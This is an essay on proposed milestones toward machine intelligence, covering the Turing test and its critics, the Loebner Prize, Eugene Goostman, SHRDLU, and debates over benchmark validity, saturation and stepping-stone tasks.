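# Stepping-stone tasks and communication-based benchmarks as milestones toward machine intelligence

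## What counts as a milestone toward machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that does one job such as playing chess. Many researchers have thought it too hard to attempt all at once, so they have proposed smaller targets on the way. A milestone is a result that someone names in advance as a sign of progress toward a larger goal. A stepping-stone task is a simpler task that researchers choose because they think solving it is necessary, or at least helpful, for solving a harder one later. Many of the best-known proposals are communication-based, meaning that the system receives the task, works on it or is judged through an exchange of messages. They include the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a human through written conversation; the bAbI tasks of 2015, which are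 very short stories with questions; and the CommAI tasks of 2017, which give a machine instructions and feedback in simple English.

### Why set intermediate goals

It is hard to say what counts as a milestone toward machine intelligence partly because researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites a 2007 survey in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions and summarized them as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Recent definitions of AGI also differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on tests adapted from human psychology (GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%). Expert surveys often ask instead about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical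 human. A system could meet one of these standards and miss the other, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition. More evidence about what a system can do does not necessarily resolve the disagreement. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

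The other reason is that a goal that rewards only final success gives researchers no guidance along the way. Hayes and Ford made this complaint about the Turing test in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. A player who slips up in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose, which is the same result as for a player who slips up in every line. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) thought that "solving AI" was too complex to pursue all at once and wanted intermediate targets, each a simplified but self-contained version of the final machine. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls it premature to pursue AGI directly, because the lesser abilities that AGI would need as a foundation are not yet good enough.

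Without an agreed definition of general intelligence, it is hard to know which tasks are milestones toward it. Chollet would define it first. He argues that researchers without an explicit definition fall back on implicit ones, and he sees the field's long fascination with beating humans at board games as a symptom. Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *CommAI*, declined to define intelligence. They asked what would make a machine useful to people and derived their requirements from the answer. This avoids a dispute over definitions, but the tasks then become milestones toward a useful machine, and whether such a machine would also be generally intelligent remains open.

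### How a machine learns a task

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) includes this question: "John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football?" The answer is the playground, but neither sentence gives the football's location. The reader has to infer it by combining two facts, that John has the football and that he is in the playground.

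A programmer could write rules for this task by hand, but in machine learning the program adjusts itself to fit examples. These examples are its training data, here perhaps a thousand little stories with the right answers attached. The test data are further stories that were not in the training data. The test score is the one that matters, because a system could get every training question right by memorizing the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

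Sometimes the learner is not told the right answer and receives only a reward, a number that is higher when it does well. Mikolov and colleagues proposed rewards of +1 and −1. A reward carries less information than the right answer. If the right answer is "playground" and the learner replies "kitchen", a reward of −1 is evidence that "kitchen" is wrong, but the learner must still find "playground" by trying other answers.

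Many of the systems given such tasks are neural networks, programs made of many simple arithmetical units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights slightly after each mistake, making the same mistake a little less likely. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers the football question by continuing the text. Training on so much text makes it hard to keep test data out of the training data. Weston and colleagues put their stories on the web, so the training text of a language model trained largely on web data may have included the test questions and their answers. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for private test questions for this reason in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind.

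### Four jobs for one task

A researcher who calls the football question a milestone could mean that it is a prerequisite, a training ground, a measure or a threshold. Each is a different claim, and evidence that refutes one can leave another unaffected.

A prerequisite is a task that no capable system could fail. Weston and colleagues postulated that doing well on all of their tasks is a prerequisite for full text understanding and reasoning, and they compared the tasks to the small tests that programmers run on separate parts of a piece of software. Passing does not show that a system is capable. A few lines of code that record who holds what, and where everybody is, will find the football every time but cannot hold a conversation. This does not contradict the prerequisite claim, but a system that followed stories and conversed well yet got the football question wrong would count against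 it. Such a failure can have a trivial cause. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test. The dog scores nothing, partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence, so reading is a prerequisite for the test but not for intelligence.

A training ground is useful if practice on it helps later learning. Mikolov and colleagues called their simulated environment a "kindergarten" and compared it to school arithmetic, in which pupils work through artificial problems and later use the skill in ordinary life. The score on the football question matters little here. A better test compares two copies of the same learner. One practices on football stories while the other spends as long on something unrelated, and then both tackle a harder question, such as where an apple was before it reached the kitchen (which takes three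 facts instead of two). If the football-trained copy needs just as many examples as the other, the practice was worthless as preparation, even if it ended with a perfect football score. A task can also be a prerequisite without being a good training ground, because a mature system may need to be able to find the football but could learn to do so while training on other tasks.

Using the task as a measure assumes that scores on it rise as systems get closer to the goal. A single question cannot show this, but a benchmark of a thousand similar stories might. The assumption is wrong if scores rise while the wider ability does not improve. In the two-sentence story, the playground is the only place mentioned, so a system can answer correctly by repeating whatever place it finds. The original has a third sentence, in which Bob goes to the kitchen, so that method is no longer enough, but a system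 that always names the first place would still answer the question about the ball correctly.

Passing a threshold task settles a question, such as whether a machine understands language or whether it thinks. A single system that passes without having the ability in question refutes the claim that a task is a threshold. The few lines of code that left the prerequisite claim intact therefore rule out the football question as a threshold. The Turing test is the more usual candidate. Failing a threshold task need not prove anything. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) granted that a machine might lose his game because it thought in a way very unlike a person's, but he replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Chollet doubts that any ordinary task can serve as a threshold. People have to learn chess to play it well, so their skill is fair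 evidence of a general ability to learn. The same skill in a machine is not, because engineers can build a machine for chess alone. On his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

Baroni and colleagues called their requirements prerequisites for teaching a machine more advanced skills, and did not claim that meeting them would produce a fully intelligent one. Readers of a high score are often less careful, and can easily mistake success on a prerequisite for a measure of intelligence. The general worry about intermediate tasks is that a system can succeed at one using methods that bring it no closer to the larger goal.

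### What a score can tell

Psychologists faced a similar worry long ago with tests of personality and intelligence. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The "construct" is an ability such as reasoning, which can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the football question measures the ability to combine facts, systems that do well on it should also do well on other tests of that ability, and that link should be stronger than the link to, say, spelling. Burden puts the most weight on prediction. People test a system to learn how it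 will behave outside the test, so a score that doesn't help predict that behavior has little use.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined the ability in question, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Narrower terms such as "harmlessness" can therefore be disputed just as "intelligence" is.

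A benchmark can also simply wear out. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, *s*₁ − *s*₅, and divide it by the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. Calling the result *R*, they define the saturation index as exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the top systems are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well apart. For accuracy scores on a test of *n* questions, the standard error is

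√[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ].

The index uses √*n* where a textbook formula would use *n*, the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. With 10,000 questions, a best score of 96% and a fifth-best score of 95% give an index of about 0.89. If the fifth-best system scored only 80%, the index would be practically zero.

A high index does not by itself show that systems have solved a benchmark. Five systems scoring between 30% and 31% on the same test would get 0.98, although they fail most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and reserve "saturation" for cases where scores are also near the benchmark's ceiling, but they concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the sample included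 only four private benchmarks, so the evidence is weak. Even true saturation is a sign of progress only if the test was valid, in which case systems have mastered the task. A saturated test that was too small or too shallow has only stopped detecting differences that still exist between systems.

How fast a system learns is separate from what it can do. If two systems both answer every football question correctly, one after ten training stories and the other after ten thousand, an ordinary benchmark ranks them equal. Chollet argues that experimenters can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't show how well a system generalizes. He would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. Baroni and colleagues had already called for something similar, a continuous flow of new tasks with the amount of data needed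 for each as a basic part of the score. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that defining intelligence by learning is practical because evaluators can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on performance leaves them to benchmark everything. The paper nonetheless rejects Chollet's definition as inconsistent, because he also describes human cognition as general only in a limited sense. Tests of learning remain scarce. Burnell and colleagues make learning one of the ten faculties in their scheme and list it among the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

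### Why so many of the tasks use language

The practical case for language begins with people's need to tell a machine what they want and to understand what it produces. Mikolov and colleagues observed that building a machine for complex work would make little sense if people could do neither. Natural language is the easiest way for them to do both, and a machine that mastered it would also gain access to most of what humans have written.

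Language can also be used to pose many kinds of tasks. Turing thought the question-and-answer method suitable for almost any field of human endeavor, and his sample questions range from a sonnet to a chess problem. Weston and colleagues similarly said 65 years later that more or less any task can be posed as a question. The subject need not be language itself, and an instruction can be about putting a red block on a blue one.

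The football question is also free to grade, because its answer is one word that a computer can mark right or wrong. Exact matching of this kind appears in 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that a machine raised on language might miss skills that people gain by observing the world, and were prepared to add more perceptual exercises if that became a problem. The arguments for communication-based tasks also conflict. Open conversation, with its requests for clarification and changes of subject, is better for instruction and breadth, but one-word replies are easier to score. Weston and colleagues chose questions and answers partly because general dialogue was so difficult to score automatically. The Turing test uses open conversation and relies on a human judge to score it.

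## 1950 to 2014: conversation as the final test

### The imitation game

In the game Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part, and replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the narrower question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Copeland (2004) points out in *The Essential Turing* that Turing had already sketched a restricted version of the game in an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*. Later versions usually drop the task of telling a man from a woman.

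Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Turing's 30% was a guess at how often machines would fool interrogators by 2000, though many people have since taken it for his pass mark. His description of the game sets the standard by comparing the machine with the man it replaces. If interrogators confuse the man with the woman in 40% of games, the machine would have to do equally well, so 30% would fall short.

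### The child machine

The last part of the paper discusses how to build such a player. Turing expected engineers to supply enough storage and speed, and thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket," but he wanted a faster method. If they worked every day, they would write just over a billion digits, which is about the storage he thought the game would need.

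Turing suggested building a child machine, a simple program that would reach adult ability through education. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, in which case programmers would have to write only the mechanism. Teaching the machine might take about as much work as teaching a human child. Turing did not expect to find a good design at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

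The simplest child machines would learn from rewards and punishments. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward makes it more likely. Turing had taught a machine of his own a few things this way, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. He also recognized that the method could only be part of an education, because a teacher with no other way of communicating can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. If each one amounts to a yes or a no, it takes about ten to pick out one word from a thousand, and about 2,000 to convey a poem of 200 words. Turing imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who received a blow for every wrong guess.

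He therefore wanted a separate, "unemotional" channel on which the teacher could give orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey the language, and after that one order could do the work of many blows. He also considered building a system of logic into the machine. If the teacher then says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and starts on its homework. (Mikolov and colleagues revived the child machine in their roadmap of 2015.)

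Turing proposed both a threshold, the imitation game, and a staged route to it, but he said little about the stages. He gave no curriculum and named no result short of the game itself that would show that a machine was on course. He suggested starting either with abstract activities such as chess or with good sense organs and lessons in English, and thought that people should try both. Most of the philosophers who discussed his paper argued about the threshold.

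### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block tried to show that a machine could cross the threshold with no intelligence at all. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), began by repairing the test. Judges may be gullible, or prejudiced against machines, so he took the judge out and considered a stronger claim, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anybody might say. His argument against it has five steps:

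1. If the claim is true, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
3. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
4. A machine could search the list for a conversation that begins like the present one and type out its next line. It would then have the capacity.
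5. Such a machine is not intelligent, so the claim is false.

The programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Every pun the machine produces is one that some programmer has already thought of, and Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster." To support this conclusion, he described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block did not think this ruled out intelligent machines in general. In his view, a program with its own methods for learning and solving problems would deserve credit for what it did, even though people had designed it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but maintains that its linguistic behavior shows this without anyone having to look inside.

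The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block calculated its size himself. Starting from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, he arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation per atom would run out of atoms at the sixth sentence. Block's smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but fifty remarks from the interrogator would still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

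His answer was that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is convincing as an answer about definitions. But a milestone is normally offered as evidence, and the calculation is then very relevant, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour is not looking up whole conversations in a table.

Block also mentioned a smaller machine that is harder to dismiss. It would combine a modest store of prepared conversations with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords and turned them into questions, so a remark about a father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People in a long test get bored, misread things and wander off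 the point, and Block thought that a machine that only had to match them might need far less than a complete table.

### French's seagulls, and other versions of the test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, Robert French (1990) agreed with Turing that any machine that passed his test would be intelligent, but he thought only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He imagined a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's two philosophers cannot define flight, so they agree to certify as flying anything they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. The philosophers' test is for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thought Turing had likewise devised a test for thinking like a human being.

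To identify the machine, French's interrogator asks both players to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to find the first awful and the second rather cute, because they half-consciously associate the made-up words with real ones such as "blob", "ugly" and "cuddly". He called such questions subcognitive. The interrogator puts them to a sample of people beforehand, and the player whose ratings are further from the sample's average is almost certainly the machine.

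French argued that a rule against subcognitive questions would not help, because ordinary-looking questions draw on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses only ordinary words, but the answer depends on knowing what children do in autumn. Associations also depend on the body. Somebody with eyes on their knees would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and an interrogator could expose them with enough questions, even though the position of a person's eyes has nothing essential to do with intelligence.

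French's claim that a machine would need human experience of its own to answer subcognitive questions could be tested by experiment. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, described a simple algorithm that uses statistics from a very large collection of text, and argued that it lets a computer without a body answer such questions. This counts against French's claim, since people's writing evidently preserves some of their associations. It doesn't answer the objection illustrated by the islanders, because a machine that has learned to find "Flugly" cute has become more like an English speaker but not necessarily more intelligent.

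French also objected that the test does not measure degrees of intelligence. Sparrows are less intelligent than dogs, and dogs are less intelligent than eight-year-old children, but a test with one pass mark cannot reflect this. Hayes and Ford made a similar complaint.

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply specialist knowledge, proposed a version of the test in 2003 that left out everyday life. A judge who is an expert in a field of science, engineering or medicine, such as cell biology, gives problems to a machine and a leading practitioner, asks both to explain their answers, and tries to tell which is which. Passing would be evidence that the machine had expertise in that field, but would not settle whether it had general intelligence.

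Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, arranged tests in a hierarchy of five levels. The first consists of toy models that reproduce some fragment of what people can do. The second is Turing's test by written messages, which Harnad would extend to a lifetime's correspondence. The third requires a robot that can also do everything people do with their bodies. The fourth adds a match with the workings of the brain, and the fifth a match with the whole physical makeup of a person. Harnad favored the robot test. French (2000) saw no need for a harder test than the written one, which he thought was already too hard for any machine that was not a physical, social and behavioral copy of a person. The hierarchy is also little help in setting milestones on the way to Turing's test, because it puts all lesser machines in a single level.

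### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, funded the first public contest in 1991. He offered $100,000 for the first machine to pass the Turing test and a smaller prize every year for the most humanlike entry. *Turing Test Round One* (1991), the Computer Museum's announcement of the event, quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, head of the prize committee, as claiming that any computer that passed the unrestricted test would be "in every theoretically interesting sense, a thinking thing."

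The test held at the museum in Boston that November was restricted. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), an account by a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, the committee realized early on that no program had a chance of winning Turing's game. It therefore gave each player, human or machine, a single topic, and required the judges to keep to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile." The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, seeking people without special expertise in computer science. Each judge ranked the players from least to most human and marked where they believed the computers ended and the people began. Equipment trouble cut each conversation from the planned fifteen minutes to about seven and left only two human players against six programs.

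On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", ranked highest among the programs, and half the judges took it for a person. Across all six programs, judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts. Three judges also mistook one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one of the three judged her a computer because they thought no human would know that much about him.

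Weintraub's program relied on ELIZA's methods. When a judge remarked that a poet's whimsy was one thing and most people's another, it asked how he knew that and recited his whole sentence back to him. In a conversation about dry martinis this would have looked like a fault, but here it could count as whimsy. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, who also tend to be evasive and to answer off the point. (Weizenbaum responded with his own model of a patient, one who never replied at all, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.)

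The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have identified his own entry as a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the ban ruled out both methods.

The organizers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995. In a letter to the magazine *Salon*, Loebner (2003) called the restriction a "horrible rule" and challenged critics to say how the contest now differed from Turing's. Entrants kept choosing characters that helped their programs. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that the 1997 winner expressed strong views on Bill Clinton and the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

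The large prize meanwhile became harder to win. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that by 2001 a program had to respond verbally and visually and convince half the judges. Loebner (2001) told Harnad in an email that he had also wanted a robotics requirement, but that after the protests over sound and vision he didn't have the strength for it. The entire prize committee had resigned some time before.

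Nobody ever won the large prize. At the last contest, in 2019, Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won the annual award for the fifth time, according to AISB (2019), the British AI society that had organized the event since 2014. The BBC reported in *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* that members of the public would judge that year's contest and that no humans would compete. The contest was therefore no longer a Turing test, because the judges did not have to tell a machine from a person.

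### Bigger springs

Shieber thought the contest was badly designed. Turing had inferred that if people show intelligence in open conversation, so does a machine that nobody can tell apart from them there. That inference fails once the committee restricts the conversation. The restriction also didn't make the task clear or manageable. If the topic was Washington, Shieber thought a judge could naturally ask whether the Washington zoo has many marmosets, but one of the referees wanted to rule out such questions because they were not strictly about the city. Shieber distinguished domains, such as finance, from tasks, such as withdrawing money from an account. Researchers can limit a task until a machine has some hope of doing it, but narrowing the domain leaves all the difficulties of conversation in place.

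His main objection was that the prize came too early. He compared it with the Kremer Prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. Nobody was seriously trying to build one then, so the prize brought people into the field. The science needed already existed, and a team won in 1977 by combining it well.

Shieber then imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in 1492. A clever man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the airfoil within a year, so everybody builds bigger springs for the next one. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Robert Epstein, who organized the 1991 contest, had similarly said that AI had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber replied that the field had advanced a good deal, but through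 small results that could not yet affect a full Turing test. He considered the annual contest useless as a measure because better tricks would raise the scores more than scientific progress, which would not raise them at all. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

Better rules would not have satisfied him, because he thought that any behavioral test narrow enough for the machines of his day would also reward tricks. His example was a series of government-sponsored contests in extracting information from messages, where entrants had gradually replaced sophisticated language analysis with keyword spotting and templates. He proposed instead that a committee occasionally award a prize for original discoveries, whether or not they improved any machine's conversation. This is a challenge to every kind of intermediate test, because it leaves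 experts' judgment as the only measure of progress until machines can nearly pass the final test.

Loebner defended himself in *Why a Loebner Prize*, writing that his primary purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without running it. He also hoped to advance AI and measure its state each year. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, since their weaknesses would encourage others to enter. He thought that an annual prize answered the point about springs, because entrants who knew there would always be another contest could plan for the long term. He also suggested that a craze for flying on springs might have had benefits of its own, such as a softer ride for Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside.

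Loebner got people to hold the test, and the 1991 contest showed how readily some judges would take a simple program for a person. The prize measured progress in AI about as poorly as Shieber expected. Worswick wrote Mitsuku's rules by hand, so the winning method in 2019 was still similar to ELIZA's, though on a much larger scale. The contest had mostly measured how well hobbyists wrote such rules.

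### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges had five-minute typed conversations with a program and a hidden person at the same time. Ten of them, or 33%, mistook a program named Eugene Goostman for the human, and the university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program's makers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine.

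Critics objected at once to the persona, because a judge could blame an ignorant answer on the boy's age and a garbled one on his English. PARRY had used the same tactic, and the girl on the desert island was a similar device. As the organizers stressed, their judges could ask about anything they liked, unlike those of 1991, but the persona excused many of the failures that a free choice of questions is supposed to expose.

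The other dispute was over the pass mark. The university used the 30% in Turing's forecast, which he had not offered as a standard. His description of the game compares the machine's success with that of a person trying to deceive the judge, so 33% means little without a matching figure for people. The sample was also small. If two of the ten judges who were fooled had decided differently, the rate would have been 27%, and with thirty judges the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Even if the result fulfills the forecast, it came fourteen years late, and Goostman's programmers had written its responses by hand instead of educating the machine as Turing had in mind.

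## 1970 to 2014: toy worlds, graded challenges and doubts about partial progress

### SHRDLU

ELIZA and its imitators kept conversations going without working out what people meant. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished SHRDLU, a program that could work out what people meant, but only when the subject was toy blocks. It moved a simulated robot arm over a table that held a box and some colored blocks and pyramids. This was a toy world, a small simulated setting whose objects and rules the experimenter fixes. Winograd typed instructions and questions in English, and the program's replies appeared on the screen.

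In the best-known demonstration, he first asked for a big red block. The program moved a green cube off the top of it, then picked up the block. When he told it to grasp the pyramid, there was more than one, so the program replied that it didn't understand which pyramid he meant. Next he told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. "It" could mean either block, so the program replied that it took the word to mean the taller one, and went ahead. The program could also answer questions about what *SHRDLU the Robot* calls the "motives" of its actions.

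*WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU* lists the parts that made this possible. A dictionary stored each word's grammatical features and meaning. A deductive system, Planner, helped interpret the sentence and drew conclusions from it, using rules about how blocks behave. For example, the arm can't lift a block while something is standing on it, so the request for the red block produced the subgoal of moving the green cube. The program recorded its goals, so if Winograd asked why it had moved the cube, it could look up which goal the move had served.

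All this depended on how little there was on the table. Winograd could write down everything that mattered about a few blocks, but he could not have done the same for a kitchen. A larger dictionary would not have solved the problem. Winograd could tell the program which objects he owned, for instance, and it would then answer questions about them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that the program had only attached a label to those objects and did not understand what owning something is. It had no information about buying, lending or stealing, and a programmer who tried to supply it would soon have to explain money and promises as well. Winograd himself later became a critic of the approach. (When Mikolov and colleagues proposed a new toy world in 2015, they wanted the machine to learn its skills there, so that it could go on learning elsewhere.)

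### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, had already described the mistake of expecting too much from such a program. He called it the fallacy of the successful first step, and he had seen it in machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the project's leaders thought machines might produce useful translations within five years.

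Bar-Hillel replied in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers know the pen is a playpen because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Neither a dictionary nor a grammar tells them how big these things are. Bar-Hillel thought no program would ever have enough such knowledge to translate well unaided. The 1954 program had none, but its makers had chosen sentences that didn't require any.

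The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general criticism of AI. He argued that researchers wrongly assume their programs lie on a continuum with human intelligence at the far end, so that every improvement brings them closer. It is often much easier to get a machine to do something badly than to improve it until it does it well, and early successes tend to come from settings that leave out the hard part. An early success is therefore poor evidence that more of the same work will reach the goal. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison to the first monkey that climbed a tree and claimed progress toward the moon. He also applied the argument to SHRDLU. Researchers hoped to build the everyday world by combining many toy worlds, but he thought a toy world was not a piece of the everyday world, because its designer had removed the background understanding that everything else depends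 on.

The argument's weakness is that some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 covered 120 feet, and it was progress toward crossing the Atlantic by air because their way of controlling an airplane still worked when airplanes became larger and faster. Climbing a taller tree, by contrast, doesn't help anyone reach the moon. The fallacy is to assume, without checking, that a method will keep working on harder problems. Researchers can check by lifting one restriction at a time and recording how much extra work each change requires. SHRDLU did badly by this standard because somebody had to write new rules for every new subject. Machine translation is a mixed case. Bar-Hillel was too pessimistic about what machines could do, since later programs learned to resolve many ambiguities like the one about the pen. But he was right about the first step,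 because those programs learned from huge collections of text and not by adding to the six rules of 1954.

### Challenges slightly out of reach

By 2005 few AI researchers were trying to pass the Turing test. The computer scientist Paul Cohen blamed the test itself, and asked what sort of challenge would lead to more capable machines. Like Hayes and Ford, he complained that failing the test gave researchers no guidance. He compared it to a rejection letter after a job interview, which leaves the applicant wondering whether the problem was his qualifications or his shirt.

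The challenge he admired most was robot soccer. Its organizers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years, and a committee changes the rules every year so that the games get harder but never impossible. (One year it did away with special lighting.) Cohen's advice to designers of other challenges follows this model closely:

- Set a series of tasks, each slightly out of reach, that leads toward a long-term goal anybody can understand.
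- Make success simple to judge, if possible automatically, and make sure that entrants can see what went wrong.
- Have entrants share their programs, so that newcomers can start from last year's best.
- Make the task long enough for a system to hang itself, which Cohen called giving it "ample rope".

He was less sure that others would accept another of his criteria, that a challenge should allow poor performance but require breadth. He thought that programs that play chess brilliantly belonged to the past, but that a program able to play any two-person strategy game, even badly, would be a good start. One challenge he proposed, Handy Andy, was to write a five-page report on any subject. It was named after the alias of a student who sold term papers. Another, which he credited to a colleague, tested the skills of an American third-grader, including long division and arguing convincingly for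 a longer recess.

Cohen called this a developmental strategy, because children also do many things poorly and get better at all of them. The usual strategy in AI was instead to divide a problem and solve each part separately. He suspected that if robot soccer had begun with separate contests in vision, navigation and control, there would still be no team that could play a whole game.

Insisting on breadth makes the first-step fallacy harder to commit, since entrants can't leave out the difficult subjects. But a method that produces bad reports on everything may never produce good ones. Cohen presented his criteria as conjectures, and his main evidence was that robot soccer had attracted people and improved year by year. That doesn't establish that it was progress toward general intelligence, and a few years later another group of researchers looking for an AGI benchmark rejected robot soccer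 as too narrow.

### Jobs, preschools and high schools

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, also wanted to replace the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal, the employment test. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the test as even more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree.

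Unlike the Turing test, this one gives partial credit, but a thousand devices built for one job each would score the same as a single system that had learned a thousand jobs. Nilsson urged researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than automate one job at a time, but his fraction doesn't measure whether they have done so. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did before. The automatic elevator made elevator operators unnecessary, though it couldn't do most of what an operator could, such as give directions or help with luggage.

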